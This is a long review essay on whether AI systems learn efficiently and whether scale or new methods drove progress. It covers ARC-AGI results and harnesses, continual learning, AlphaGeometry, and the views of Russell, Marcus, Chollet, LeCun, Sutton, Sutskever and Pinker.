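In a 2015 study of handwriting, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum compared people and machines on concepts that were new to both. They collected 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In the main test, the learner saw one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 drawings by someone else. People were wrong 4.5 per cent of the time. The probabilistic program, which works out how someone might have drawn the character, was wrong 3.3 per cent of the time, and the best neural network in the study was wrong 8 per cent of the time.

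In 2019 the three of them reviewed the work done since. One network had reduced its error rate to 1.5 per cent, but it had trained on more alphabets and on artificially altered copies of the drawings. When Lake and his colleagues limited training to five alphabets, their own program had an error rate of 4.2 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for a popular type of network. They also complained that researchers had concentrated on this one test and neglected the others, such as inventing a new character in the style of an alphabet. The results support Russell on the value of good prior knowledge, but also show that a network without it can compensate through more training on similar problems.

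In 2023 Lake did this himself, with Baroni, by training a transformer on a long series of small invented languages to teach it to learn from a few examples. They then gave the network and 25 people 14 examples of made-up words such as "dax", each standing for coloured circles or for an operation on them, and asked for the meaning of new combinations. People were right about 81 per cent of the time and the network about 82, and the network made similar mistakes. Lake and Baroni's networks had failed this kind of test in 2017. The new network still failed on kinds of combination that were missing from its training.

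### A definition based on efficiency

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made learning from few examples the definition of intelligence itself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task shows very little, because developers can buy as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or practice. A Go program that has played millions of games and a person who has played a few thousand might be equally good, but the person learned far more efficiently. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, each task that it masters counts for

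generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

where the difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met.

Pretraining may supply the knowledge that a language model needs to learn from one example, but it also makes the fraction's denominator enormous, which complicates the defence of these models. Someone who mainly wants to know what a machine can do may reply that developers pretrain a model once and then use it for millions of tasks. This is a good argument for the model's usefulness, but usefulness isn't what Chollet wanted to measure.

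Nobody can calculate Chollet's fraction for a real system, so he built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Its puzzles require only what he considered basic knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

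In one easy puzzle, each pair of grids has green lines on a black background, and some of the black squares turn yellow in the second grid. Someone who saw only one pair might guess that the squares next to a green line change colour. But in another pair, a green shape has a gap in its outline, and the black squares inside it stay black. The rule is to colour the squares that green lines completely enclose.

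The limit of 2ᵏ hypotheses is not an obstacle here, because a grid contains much more information than a "yes" or a "no". A 10 × 10 grid with ten colours can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms. But many strange rules would still fit the demonstrations and give a different answer for the new grid, so the solver must prefer natural rules, as in Marcus's copying problem.

### Three versions

The second version, from March 2025, has similar puzzles that often combine several rules. The third, from March 2026, consists of small games. At each turn, a player gets a grid of 64 × 64 squares in 16 colours and a list of permitted moves (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The score compares the number of moves a model needs on each level with the number people needed when they first saw it. A score of 100 per cent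 means that the model finished every level at least as efficiently as people did.

People do well on all three versions. In a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues, the average person solved 64 per cent of a harder public set of version 1 puzzles, and almost every puzzle was solved by at least one person. On version 2, the average was about 60 per cent, and at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. People can also finish every game in version 3.

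The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test, keeps some puzzles private and runs models on them itself. ARC Prize's *Results* lists recent scores, and the table adds some earlier ones:

| Date | Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | 0% | – |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 76% | about 4% | – |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 37.6% | – |
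| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

(ARC Prize tested some of the older models on version 2 after its release.)

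The jump in December 2024 came from a reasoning model that cost about $200 a puzzle, by a later estimate. Costs then fell. According to Longterm Wiki, in December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 a puzzle on version 2, and a system by the company Poetiq, which repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54 per cent at $30 a puzzle. The winner of that year's public competition scored 24 per cent at 20 cents a puzzle. ARC Prize had put the cost of its human testers at about $17 a puzzle.

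### Two scores for one model

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on version 3 because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and decides, among other things, what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both:

- The Standard harness lets a model write notes and carry them forward through a game. Its other reasoning disappears between turns. Astra scored 62.7 per cent, and the whole run cost about $26,000.
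- The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. Astra scored 99.9 per cent, for about $19,000.

Press reports widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6's 7.8 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that GPT-5.6 had used the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness. That is still a very large improvement in two months. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none, so memory mattered more than reasoning effort.

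The lower score is better for comparing models, because every company's model gets the same simple interface. The higher score probably better measures whether Astra can learn a new game, since people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. François Chollet accepted that companies might use different settings as long as they report the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder.

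A good memory had already helped older models. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping GPT-5.6's reasoning and condensing its history roughly tripled its score. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Older Claude models using this harness scored 99 per cent on the public games without any change to their weights. ARC Prize has not verified this result, and Zeng and colleagues inflated it by rerunning the games that went badly with a stronger model and keeping the better score.

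This is a hybrid system of the kind Marcus recommends, although the models wrote the symbolic part themselves. Astra needed less help, and ARC Prize found that it described the games with logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. Astra also used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

ARC Prize's list of results doesn't give the harness for the November scores. Its figure for Astra matches the Provider Adapter run, so the other scores near 100 per cent probably come from similar runs.

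### Practising for the test

Developers can train models on any number of puzzles that resemble ARC-AGI, and many do. OpenAI told ARC Prize that o3 had trained on three quarters of the public training puzzles for version 1. The team that won the 2025 competition generated about 100,000 new puzzles for training. That year ARC Prize also noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning used the test's code matching numbers to colours, although the prompt gave the puzzle in numbers and never mentioned colours or ARC. The model had evidently seen many such puzzles in training.

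This kind of training is legitimate, and each private puzzle still requires a new rule. But by Chollet's definition the training counts as experience, so a high score after 100,000 practice puzzles shows less efficient learning than the same score after ten. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the variety of a model's training examples can matter more than the model's size for handling new combinations. If so, practice puzzles help because they leave fewer combinations that are new to the model.

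The best evidence that models practise for a particular format is that some do very badly when it changes. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on version 2 and 7.8 on version 3. In November 2026 a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5 per cent on version 1, 81.7 on version 2 and 2.55 on version 3. A person who could solve nearly all the grid puzzles would surely make some progress in the games. But part of the drop must come from poor memory between turns, as OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 shows.

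Models have also taken less time to do well on each new version: five years on version 1, a little over a year on version 2 and less than six months on version 3. This could mean that models are getting better at learning, or that developers are getting quicker at training them for a new test. The Decoder notes that Anthropic didn't explain Claude Opus 5's sudden improvement in July, and considers targeted training a plausible cause.

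A harness can suit particular games too. The ARC-AGI-3 paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent on a variant of one public game without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from researchers at Duke University. On another game it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness. Astra's result is harder to attribute to a tailored harness, because it covers private games and the harness contains nothing specific to them. A test in a new format, given to models that developers finished before anyone had seen it, would settle the matter. Version 3 was close to such a test in March 2026, when the best model scored about 0.5 per cent, but the leading models of that autumn all came later.

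On the evidence so far, the best models can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar game as quickly as people can. The companies haven't published how much practice on similar games the models needed beforehand. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games are small and predictable, with a fixed goal, unlike most things people learn.

### Learning that lasts

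A person who learns a game still knows it days later and can build on it, but a model that learns one from its prompt has to start again next time unless somebody saves its notes. Learning new things permanently without losing old ones is called continual learning, and gradient descent is bad at it. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums with a one in them, such as 4 + 1, and then on sums with a two. As it learned the twos, it quickly forgot the ones, because the same weights stored both and the new training adjusted them only to improve performance on the twos.

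Researchers have several partial remedies. They can mix old examples with the new ones, which works well but means keeping the old data and training on it again. They can leave most of the weights alone and train a small added set, which usually forgets less but also learns less. Or they can make it costly to change the weights that matter most for old tasks. In a method that DeepMind published in 2017, the network minimises

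L(new task) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is a weight's old value, Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets how strongly the network protects them. As the tasks add up, more and more weights become expensive to change, and the network has less room to learn.

Even a single new text is hard for a language model to absorb. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tested whether a small language model could learn a passage by updating its weights, then answer questions without seeing the passage again. Training on the passage itself barely helped, and the model got about 33 per cent right. Another version, which first learned by reinforcement learning to rewrite passages as useful training material for itself, reached 47 per cent. As it trained on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

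Some products update their models from use. The company that makes the code editor Cursor said in 2025 that it retrained its suggestion model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. This is continual learning, but it isn't few-shot learning, because it involved hundreds of millions of requests a day. In-context learning can work from few examples but isn't continual, and so far no widely used system learns in both ways, as people do.

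Memory outside the network may make this less important than it sounds. A model that keeps good notes and can search them gets some of the benefits, as the Provider Adapter shows, and people rely on notes too. But a skill such as judging a position in Go is hard to record in a note, because it depends on many small adjustments that nobody knows how to write down.

### Learning from physical trials

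Slow learning is an obvious problem for robots, because they can't practise faster than real time and they break things. OpenAI's robot hand had about 13,000 years of simulated practice before it handled a real Rubik's Cube. A network can learn from much less if it learns to predict the results of its movements and then practises mostly on its own predictions. In 2022 Philipp Wu and colleagues at Berkeley used this method to teach a four-legged robot to get up and walk in about an hour, with no simulator. When they started pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or roll back onto its feet.

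Pretraining seems to help with physical skills too. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini Robotics model, which builds on a language model, could learn several short tasks from at most 100 demonstrations each. That is far fewer than a network trained from scratch would need, but a person usually needs only one or two.

Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier models at controlling robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do. It scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, while GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. If the claim is right, the model can apply knowledge it learned elsewhere to physical tasks. But a simulated robot can easily start again after every mistake, so the score doesn't show how many attempts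 the model would need with a real one.

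## Whether scale or new methods brought the gains since 2020

In 2020, Russell said that he just smiled at plans to add another three orders of magnitude. OpenAI had recently trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ operations. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated that its training took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the largest estimate it had published by that September. That is roughly 1,600 times the figure for GPT-3, so developers have now made the increase Russell was talking about. Their models are far more capable than GPT-3, but developers also changed nearly everything else about them.

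### The thousandfold increase

A clean experiment would be to train GPT-3 again with the same design, kind of text and task, changing only the size of the network and the amount of training. Grok 4 differs from GPT-3 in much more than scale. At its launch, xAI indicated that Grok 4's training used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, which would leave pretraining at roughly 800 times GPT-3's total. Grok 4 could also run programs and search the web.

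The best models were often not the largest. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's computation. GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much pretraining computation as GPT-3, according to the forum post *Notes and updates on GPT-5*. So most leading models up to September 2025 used less than about 300 times GPT-3's computation.

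The closest thing to Russell's thousandfold increase is GPT-4.5, from February 2025. OpenAI pretrained it with about ten times as much computation as GPT-4, or a thousand times as much as GPT-3, and did not train it to reason at length. OpenAI published its scores beside those of GPT-4o, an earlier model without reasoning training, and o3-mini, a small model with it:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
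|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38% | 63% | 15% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| School competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9% | 37% | 87% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on all three tests. But o3-mini did far better at mathematics with much less factual knowledge, so making the model larger was an inefficient way to improve at mathematics. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 is also an imperfect test of scale, because OpenAI had probably improved its data and methods between the two.

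In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow checked whether GPT-4.5 performed worse than expected for its size. The comparison used the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, which have between 1 and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them all within eight months, so it had little time to improve its methods between releases. If GPT-4 had improved along the same trend with ten times the computation, its scores would have been about the same as GPT-4.5's or slightly lower. This is good evidence that pretraining still worked, though the trend comes from another company's models, and Meta made the smallest ones partly by compressing larger ones.

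OpenAI still seems to have been disappointed with GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, and saw this as "a big disaster".

### Better results from less pretraining

Earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times as much computation as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue this pattern, as Transformer points out. OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

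Epoch AI attributes this to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much computation for pretraining as for all later training. The new training let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. A company that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now spend $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure is rough, because it comes from limited data and varies from one test to another.

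These savings can't keep growing at the same rate. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase computation for reasoning training tenfold every four months. Reasoning training that started at 1 per cent of the pretraining budget would match that budget after eight months, and expanding it further would then be as expensive as expanding pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more computation than GPT-4.5.

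DeepSeek-R1 gives a better idea of how much methods alone can do. According to the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead*, its pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, only about ten times GPT-3's total and at least a hundred times less than GPT-4.5's. DeepSeek used that computation differently, training on 15 trillion tokens where GPT-3 had 300 billion. The network also uses just 37 billion of its parameters for each token, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. GPT-3 got 9 per cent of five-digit additions right, whereas R1 solves most AIME problems. Ten times more computation can't explain that improvement by itself, since GPT-4 had a hundred times more than GPT-3 and could solve hardly any AIME problems.

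A small model can learn from text that a larger one generated, and Epoch AI points out that it isn't obvious whether training figures in general should then count the larger model's training. The figures also leave out the work of finding better methods. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments, not to training the models it released or running them for customers. Finding new methods therefore depends partly on computation, but using computation to find a new kind of training is still different from making the same system larger.

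### Algorithms and data

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, estimated how fast pretraining had become more efficient. They compared more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months. If that rate held for the 64 months from GPT-3 to September 2025, there would have been eight halvings, a 256-fold gain in efficiency. Together with a 1,600-fold increase in computation, that would be equivalent to about 400,000 times the computation used to train GPT-3. On a logarithmic scale, which suits power laws, computation would account for 57 per cent of this growth and better algorithms and data for 43 per cent.

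Ho's team thought the halving time could be between 5 and 14 months, so the gain over those 64 months could be between 24-fold and about 7,000-fold.

In 2025, a group at MIT led by Hans Gundlach removed recent improvements from small transformers one at a time to measure how much each had helped. These improvements, together with others from the literature, explained a gain of less than a hundredfold, but Ho's estimate implied about 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023. Most of the missing gain came from replacing older recurrent networks with transformers, whose advantage is modest on a small computing budget and grows large as computation increases.

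So there may be no fixed answer to how much of the progress came from scale and how much from algorithms. If a new design is worth little without a lot of computation, and computation is worth much less without the new design, dividing the credit between them is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. This lends some support to Sutton, who recommends methods that keep improving with more computation. It lends less support to the pretraining-only claim, because the progress also required inventing the transformer.

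### More attempts and better tools

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it gave figures that partly separate the effect of training from that of the computation a model uses to answer. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems (the 9 per cent above is from a later test). With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74 per cent. Its score rose to 83 per cent when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93 per cent when a program trained to score solutions picked the best of 1,000. Most of the improvement came with one attempt, though each attempt used a long chain of thought and so needed more computation than an answer from GPT-4o.

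Repeated attempts are most useful when something can reliably recognise a right answer. A model that solves a problem once in 20 tries has a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of solving it at least once in 64 tries. With a proof checker, one success is enough. Without one, the model has to choose among its own answers, and the most common one may be wrong. In March 2025 TechSpot quoted the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's view that extra computation when a model is answering was "unlikely to be a silver bullet". Much of the later progress has been in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, which gives his view some support.

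Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model by comparing models before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given up to several hundred. This suggests that the training mostly helped the models find reliably what they could already find occasionally, in which case much of their reasoning ability also comes from pretraining. Some correct answers on the AIME, a mathematics competition, could have been lucky guesses, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. However, Yue's team checked some of the solutions by hand. The experiment used fairly small models and short training, and its results may not hold for the much longer training of 2026.

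The benefit of tools depends on the task. On the 2025 AIME, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 92.7 per cent without tools and 99.5 per cent when it could run Python programs. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, xAI reported that Grok 4's score rose from about 25 to 39 per cent with Python and web search. The two scores don't show how much of that gain came from running programs and how much from looking things up.

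### Whether scaling had plateaued

In March 2025 Russell told New Scientist that the huge investments in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him, because nobody had made a comparable effort to understand what was going on. He thought everyone could see by about early 2024 that the benefits of conventional scaling "had plateaued", according to TechFinitive's *Today’s large language models may never be good enough*. In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* he called the gains since GPT-4 "incremental and expensive" and said companies had invested too much to admit a mistake.

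Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a good check on part of this. It combines many benchmarks, including ones that the best models have since mastered, into a single scale. Roughly, it assumes that

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(a_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b measures how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A statistical fit then finds the values that best match all the known scores. Models that took both an old test and a new one connect the two.

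GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index, o1 scores 142, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. The acceleration began at almost exactly the time Russell thought the plateau had become obvious.

Anyone who concluded from Russell's remark that AI had stopped improving was therefore wrong. Russell was more careful, since he said "in the conventional sense", which presumably means larger networks and more data. The index can't test that claim, because it doesn't distinguish gains from reasoning training from gains from size. It also relies heavily on common benchmark subjects, such as mathematics and code, where reasoning training helps most.

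The results from GPT-4.5 are a better test, and they suggest that "incremental and expensive" is accurate but "plateaued" is too strong. Under the power law that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, ten times more computation lowers the loss by 11 per cent, so each step was always going to be small and cost ten times more than the last. In 2024, however, developers found something cheaper to scale.

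Russell also gave Live Science a reason to expect limits. He thinks the basic problem is that current approaches train "large feedforward circuits", which must be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly and still leave gaps. He again cited the beaten Go programs, which fit the argument well. It applies less directly to reasoning models, which can repeat a step by writing it out.

### What the AAAI survey found

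Russell made these remarks about a report he had helped to write. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) had asked 24 experienced researchers to describe the state of the field, and surveyed the wider community at the same time. According to the chapter on artificial general intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield it.

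The survey had 475 respondents. About 67 per cent worked mainly at universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, 53 per cent were in North America, and about a fifth were students. Few respondents probably worked at the companies that build the largest models. University researchers have a smaller financial stake in scaling but also less experience training large models.

Press reports such as Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* were probably wrong to apply the 76 per cent to all 475 respondents, because people chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 per cent chose reasoning, 31 per cent chose robots and other AI with a body, and 36 per cent answered the questions in AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter that warns about self-selection. If the questions on general intelligence drew similar shares, the 76 per cent represents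 about 110 to 200 people.

The wording of the survey question matters more than the numbers, because "current AI approaches" is ambiguous. Live Science took the question to be about large language models, and TechSpot about adding computing power and data, but the phrase could also cover reinforcement learning, reasoning models and programs like AlphaGo. A respondent who answered "unlikely" might have been rejecting only the claim that pretraining alone is enough, as Sutton does, or might have meant that the whole field needs a new idea. o1 was at most a few months old when the respondents answered, before the report came out in March 2025, so they may not have agreed on whether its training was a current approach.

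Many of them seemed to want a hybrid system instead. Among those who answered a question about reasoning, 61.8 per cent thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level, which is a rather strong form of the hybrid claim. Progress since then has not favoured this view. The models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad four months later wrote their proofs in ordinary language and had no obvious symbolic half. The newer mathematical results that come with Lean proofs fit the respondents' view better, although it's unclear how much of such a system should count as symbolic.

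Of the people who answered the questions on perception, 79 per cent said that the current perception of AI's abilities did not match reality. AAAI took this to mean that people expect too much of AI. But Henry Kautz, who chaired a different chapter of the report, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perception lags a year or two behind the technology. Live Science reported that some respondents saw the absence of GPT-5 as a sign of stagnation, though OpenAI released it five months later.

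### Who gets the credit for AlphaGeometry

Marcus instead attributes the gains to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods. In July 2025 he argued that o3 and Grok 4 had vindicated this approach by accident, because both do much better when they can run Python, and a Python program is a set of symbols and rules. He also points to AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, two DeepMind systems for olympiad mathematics.

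AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, combines a hand-written deduction engine with a small language model. The engine applies the rules of geometry to a diagram until it has derived everything it can, and the language model suggests additions to the diagram. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C.

1. The engine works out everything that follows from AB = AC, and doesn't reach the goal.
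2. The language model suggests a new point, D, halfway between B and C.
3. The engine tries again. Now AB = AC, BD = CD, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. All three sides match, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.

On harder problems the two parts alternate many times. Finding a useful new point is difficult because there are endless possible points and no rule for choosing among them.

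AlphaGeometry's language model learned to add useful points to diagrams without training on human proofs. DeepMind's researchers generated random diagrams, had a deduction engine derive facts about them, and traced which points each fact depended on. When a proof needed a point that the fact itself didn't mention, the proof became a training example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million proofs, about 9 million with added points. Belova and colleagues regard AlphaGeometry as a model for other fields. In their view, a formal language with a program that checks it turns reasoning into a search through verifiable steps. They think designers should build such languages instead of hoping that larger networks will learn good abstractions.

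DeepMind tested several combinations on 30 olympiad problems, of which an average gold medallist would solve about 26:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with new points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written advice on new points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine accounted for more than half of the problems solved, and it also generated the training data. Later in 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues solved 21 of the problems without a neural network by combining the engine with an algebraic method from the 1970s. This gives Marcus a strong case in geometry. But the trained model also clearly outperformed the hand-written advice, as Sutton would expect. And the system can only do geometry, because somebody has to write a new language and engine for each field.

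AlphaProof's results are harder to attribute to scale or new methods alone. Its language model proposes proof steps in Lean, the Lean software accepts or rejects them, and reinforcement learning makes the successful steps more probable. In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in total.

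Marcus counts AlphaProof as a hybrid because it uses Lean. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton use the same system as an example of learning from experience, writing that it started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more through its own attempts. Both descriptions are correct, because Lean supplies exact rules and the system learns all of its strategy.

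Defenders of general methods answer that people also use tools like Python and calculators, and that the network learned when to write a program and what to put in it. This seems right, but Marcus still has a practical point. If reliable systems nearly always use a rule-following program, then engineers need such programs, whether they are counted as part of the system or as outside tools.

A stronger test is whether systems can do as well without the symbolic checker. In 2025 the gold-medal systems of OpenAI and Google DeepMind beat the previous year's hybrid system while working without the checker, Lean, and within the contestants' time limit. So at this level of mathematics, a symbolic checker was useful for a time but turned out to be unnecessary, which is the pattern Sutton describes in chess and Go.

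### LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever

Some of the best-known critics of language models think the models learn the wrong thing, or learn it in the wrong way. These critics don't want symbols built in.

Yann LeCun wants machines to learn a model of the world, mainly from video. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, which makes roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much as all the text that a large language model trains on. Predicting video pixel by pixel doesn't work well, because most details, such as the movement of leaves, are unpredictable and unimportant. His alternative predicts an abstract summary. An encoder E turns the present scene x and the later scene y into vectors, and a predictor P learns to make

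‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

small, where a is an action the machine might take. To plan, the machine tries out actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to what it wants. (If the encoder gave every scene the same vector, the error would be zero and the machine would have learned nothing, so training has to prevent this.)

In June 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained such a system, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could control a robot arm in a laboratory that wasn't in its training data, and it picked up an object and moved it in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. This is a promising result on a simple task, but it doesn't show that language models can't reach the same goal. The comparison in bytes is also less impressive than it looks, because successive video frames are nearly identical. LeCun left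 Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, to develop the idea.

Sutton objects to language models for another reason. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and that they have no goal in the world that could make one answer better than another. He wants agents that act, see the results and keep learning throughout their lives. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems is a step towards this, since the reward depends on whether the answer is right rather than on what people wrote. It still falls well short, because developers supply the problems and the model stops learning before anyone uses it.

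Patel suggested that pretraining could be a good starting point for such learning. Sutton was doubtful, because in his experience researchers who begin with human knowledge become attached to it. Results since 2020 mostly support Patel. DeepSeek's loop needs a pretrained model that sometimes succeeds, and AlphaProof also began with a pretrained network. A system that learned mathematics or language from scratch through its own actions would be strong evidence for Sutton, but nobody has built one that can compete with pretrained systems.

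Ilya Sutskever's doubts are perhaps the most striking, because he helped create GPT-2 and GPT-3 as OpenAI's chief scientist. In December 2024 he told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, since "we have but one internet". A year later, as head of the company Safe Superintelligence, he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He didn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

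Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours and wins them all. He would expect a better career for a second student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He said a model that does brilliantly on tests may go back and forth between the same two bugs in ordinary work, perhaps because developers choose its reinforcement learning tasks with the tests in mind.

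The index has continued to rise at about the same rate since he said this, but the rise doesn't refute him, because the index is made of test scores, the kind of evidence he distrusts. No one outside his company can judge his alternative either. He told Patel that he had ideas about how machines could generalise as people do, but that competition prevented him from explaining them.

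## Whether general intelligence is one thing, and how close systems are

Epoch AI's index gives every model a single number for its capability. Pinker doubts that there is one quantity for such a number to measure. He said so briefly to Russell in 2020 and argued it at length two years later in two exchanges with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was about to spend a year at OpenAI. Aaronson published the first of them in June 2022 as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*

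### Many goals, many intelligences

Pinker suggested that intelligence is something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". For example, a basketball strategy can be intelligent for a team that wants to win but stupid for one that wants to lose, and it can work under professional rules but fail under college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so engineers will keep building better gadgets but never reach an all-purpose problem solver. He also saw little reason to want one, arguing that nobody cares whether the best self-driving car would also make a good babysitter.

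The definition is sensible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Andrew Gauthier, a reader of Aaronson's blog, pointed out in the comments that Pinker had moved from talking about strategies to talking about the system that produces them. One player can learn both sets of rules, and can also drive a car and empty a dishwasher. A person may be a bundle of many mechanisms, as Pinker believes, but a bundle that covers enough goals is still general in the sense that matters to anyone who wants to use it.

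Pinker doubted that larger versions of GPT-3 would stop making silly mistakes, because he thought enormous training sets could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world. He added that even a version without the mistakes would not be approaching general intelligence, "whatever that is". So a better language model could have changed his mind about the mistakes, but not about the concept of general intelligence. His remark that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show that it could produce a fake one, is out of date, because people now use its successors for both.

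### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence, but he gave the example of a program that simulates Einstein's brain a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If it could talk with similar simulations of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, together they would soon dominate the world's intellectual life. Aaronson thought almost anyone would call the result superintelligent, and it is possible in principle if brains are physical systems that a computer can simulate.

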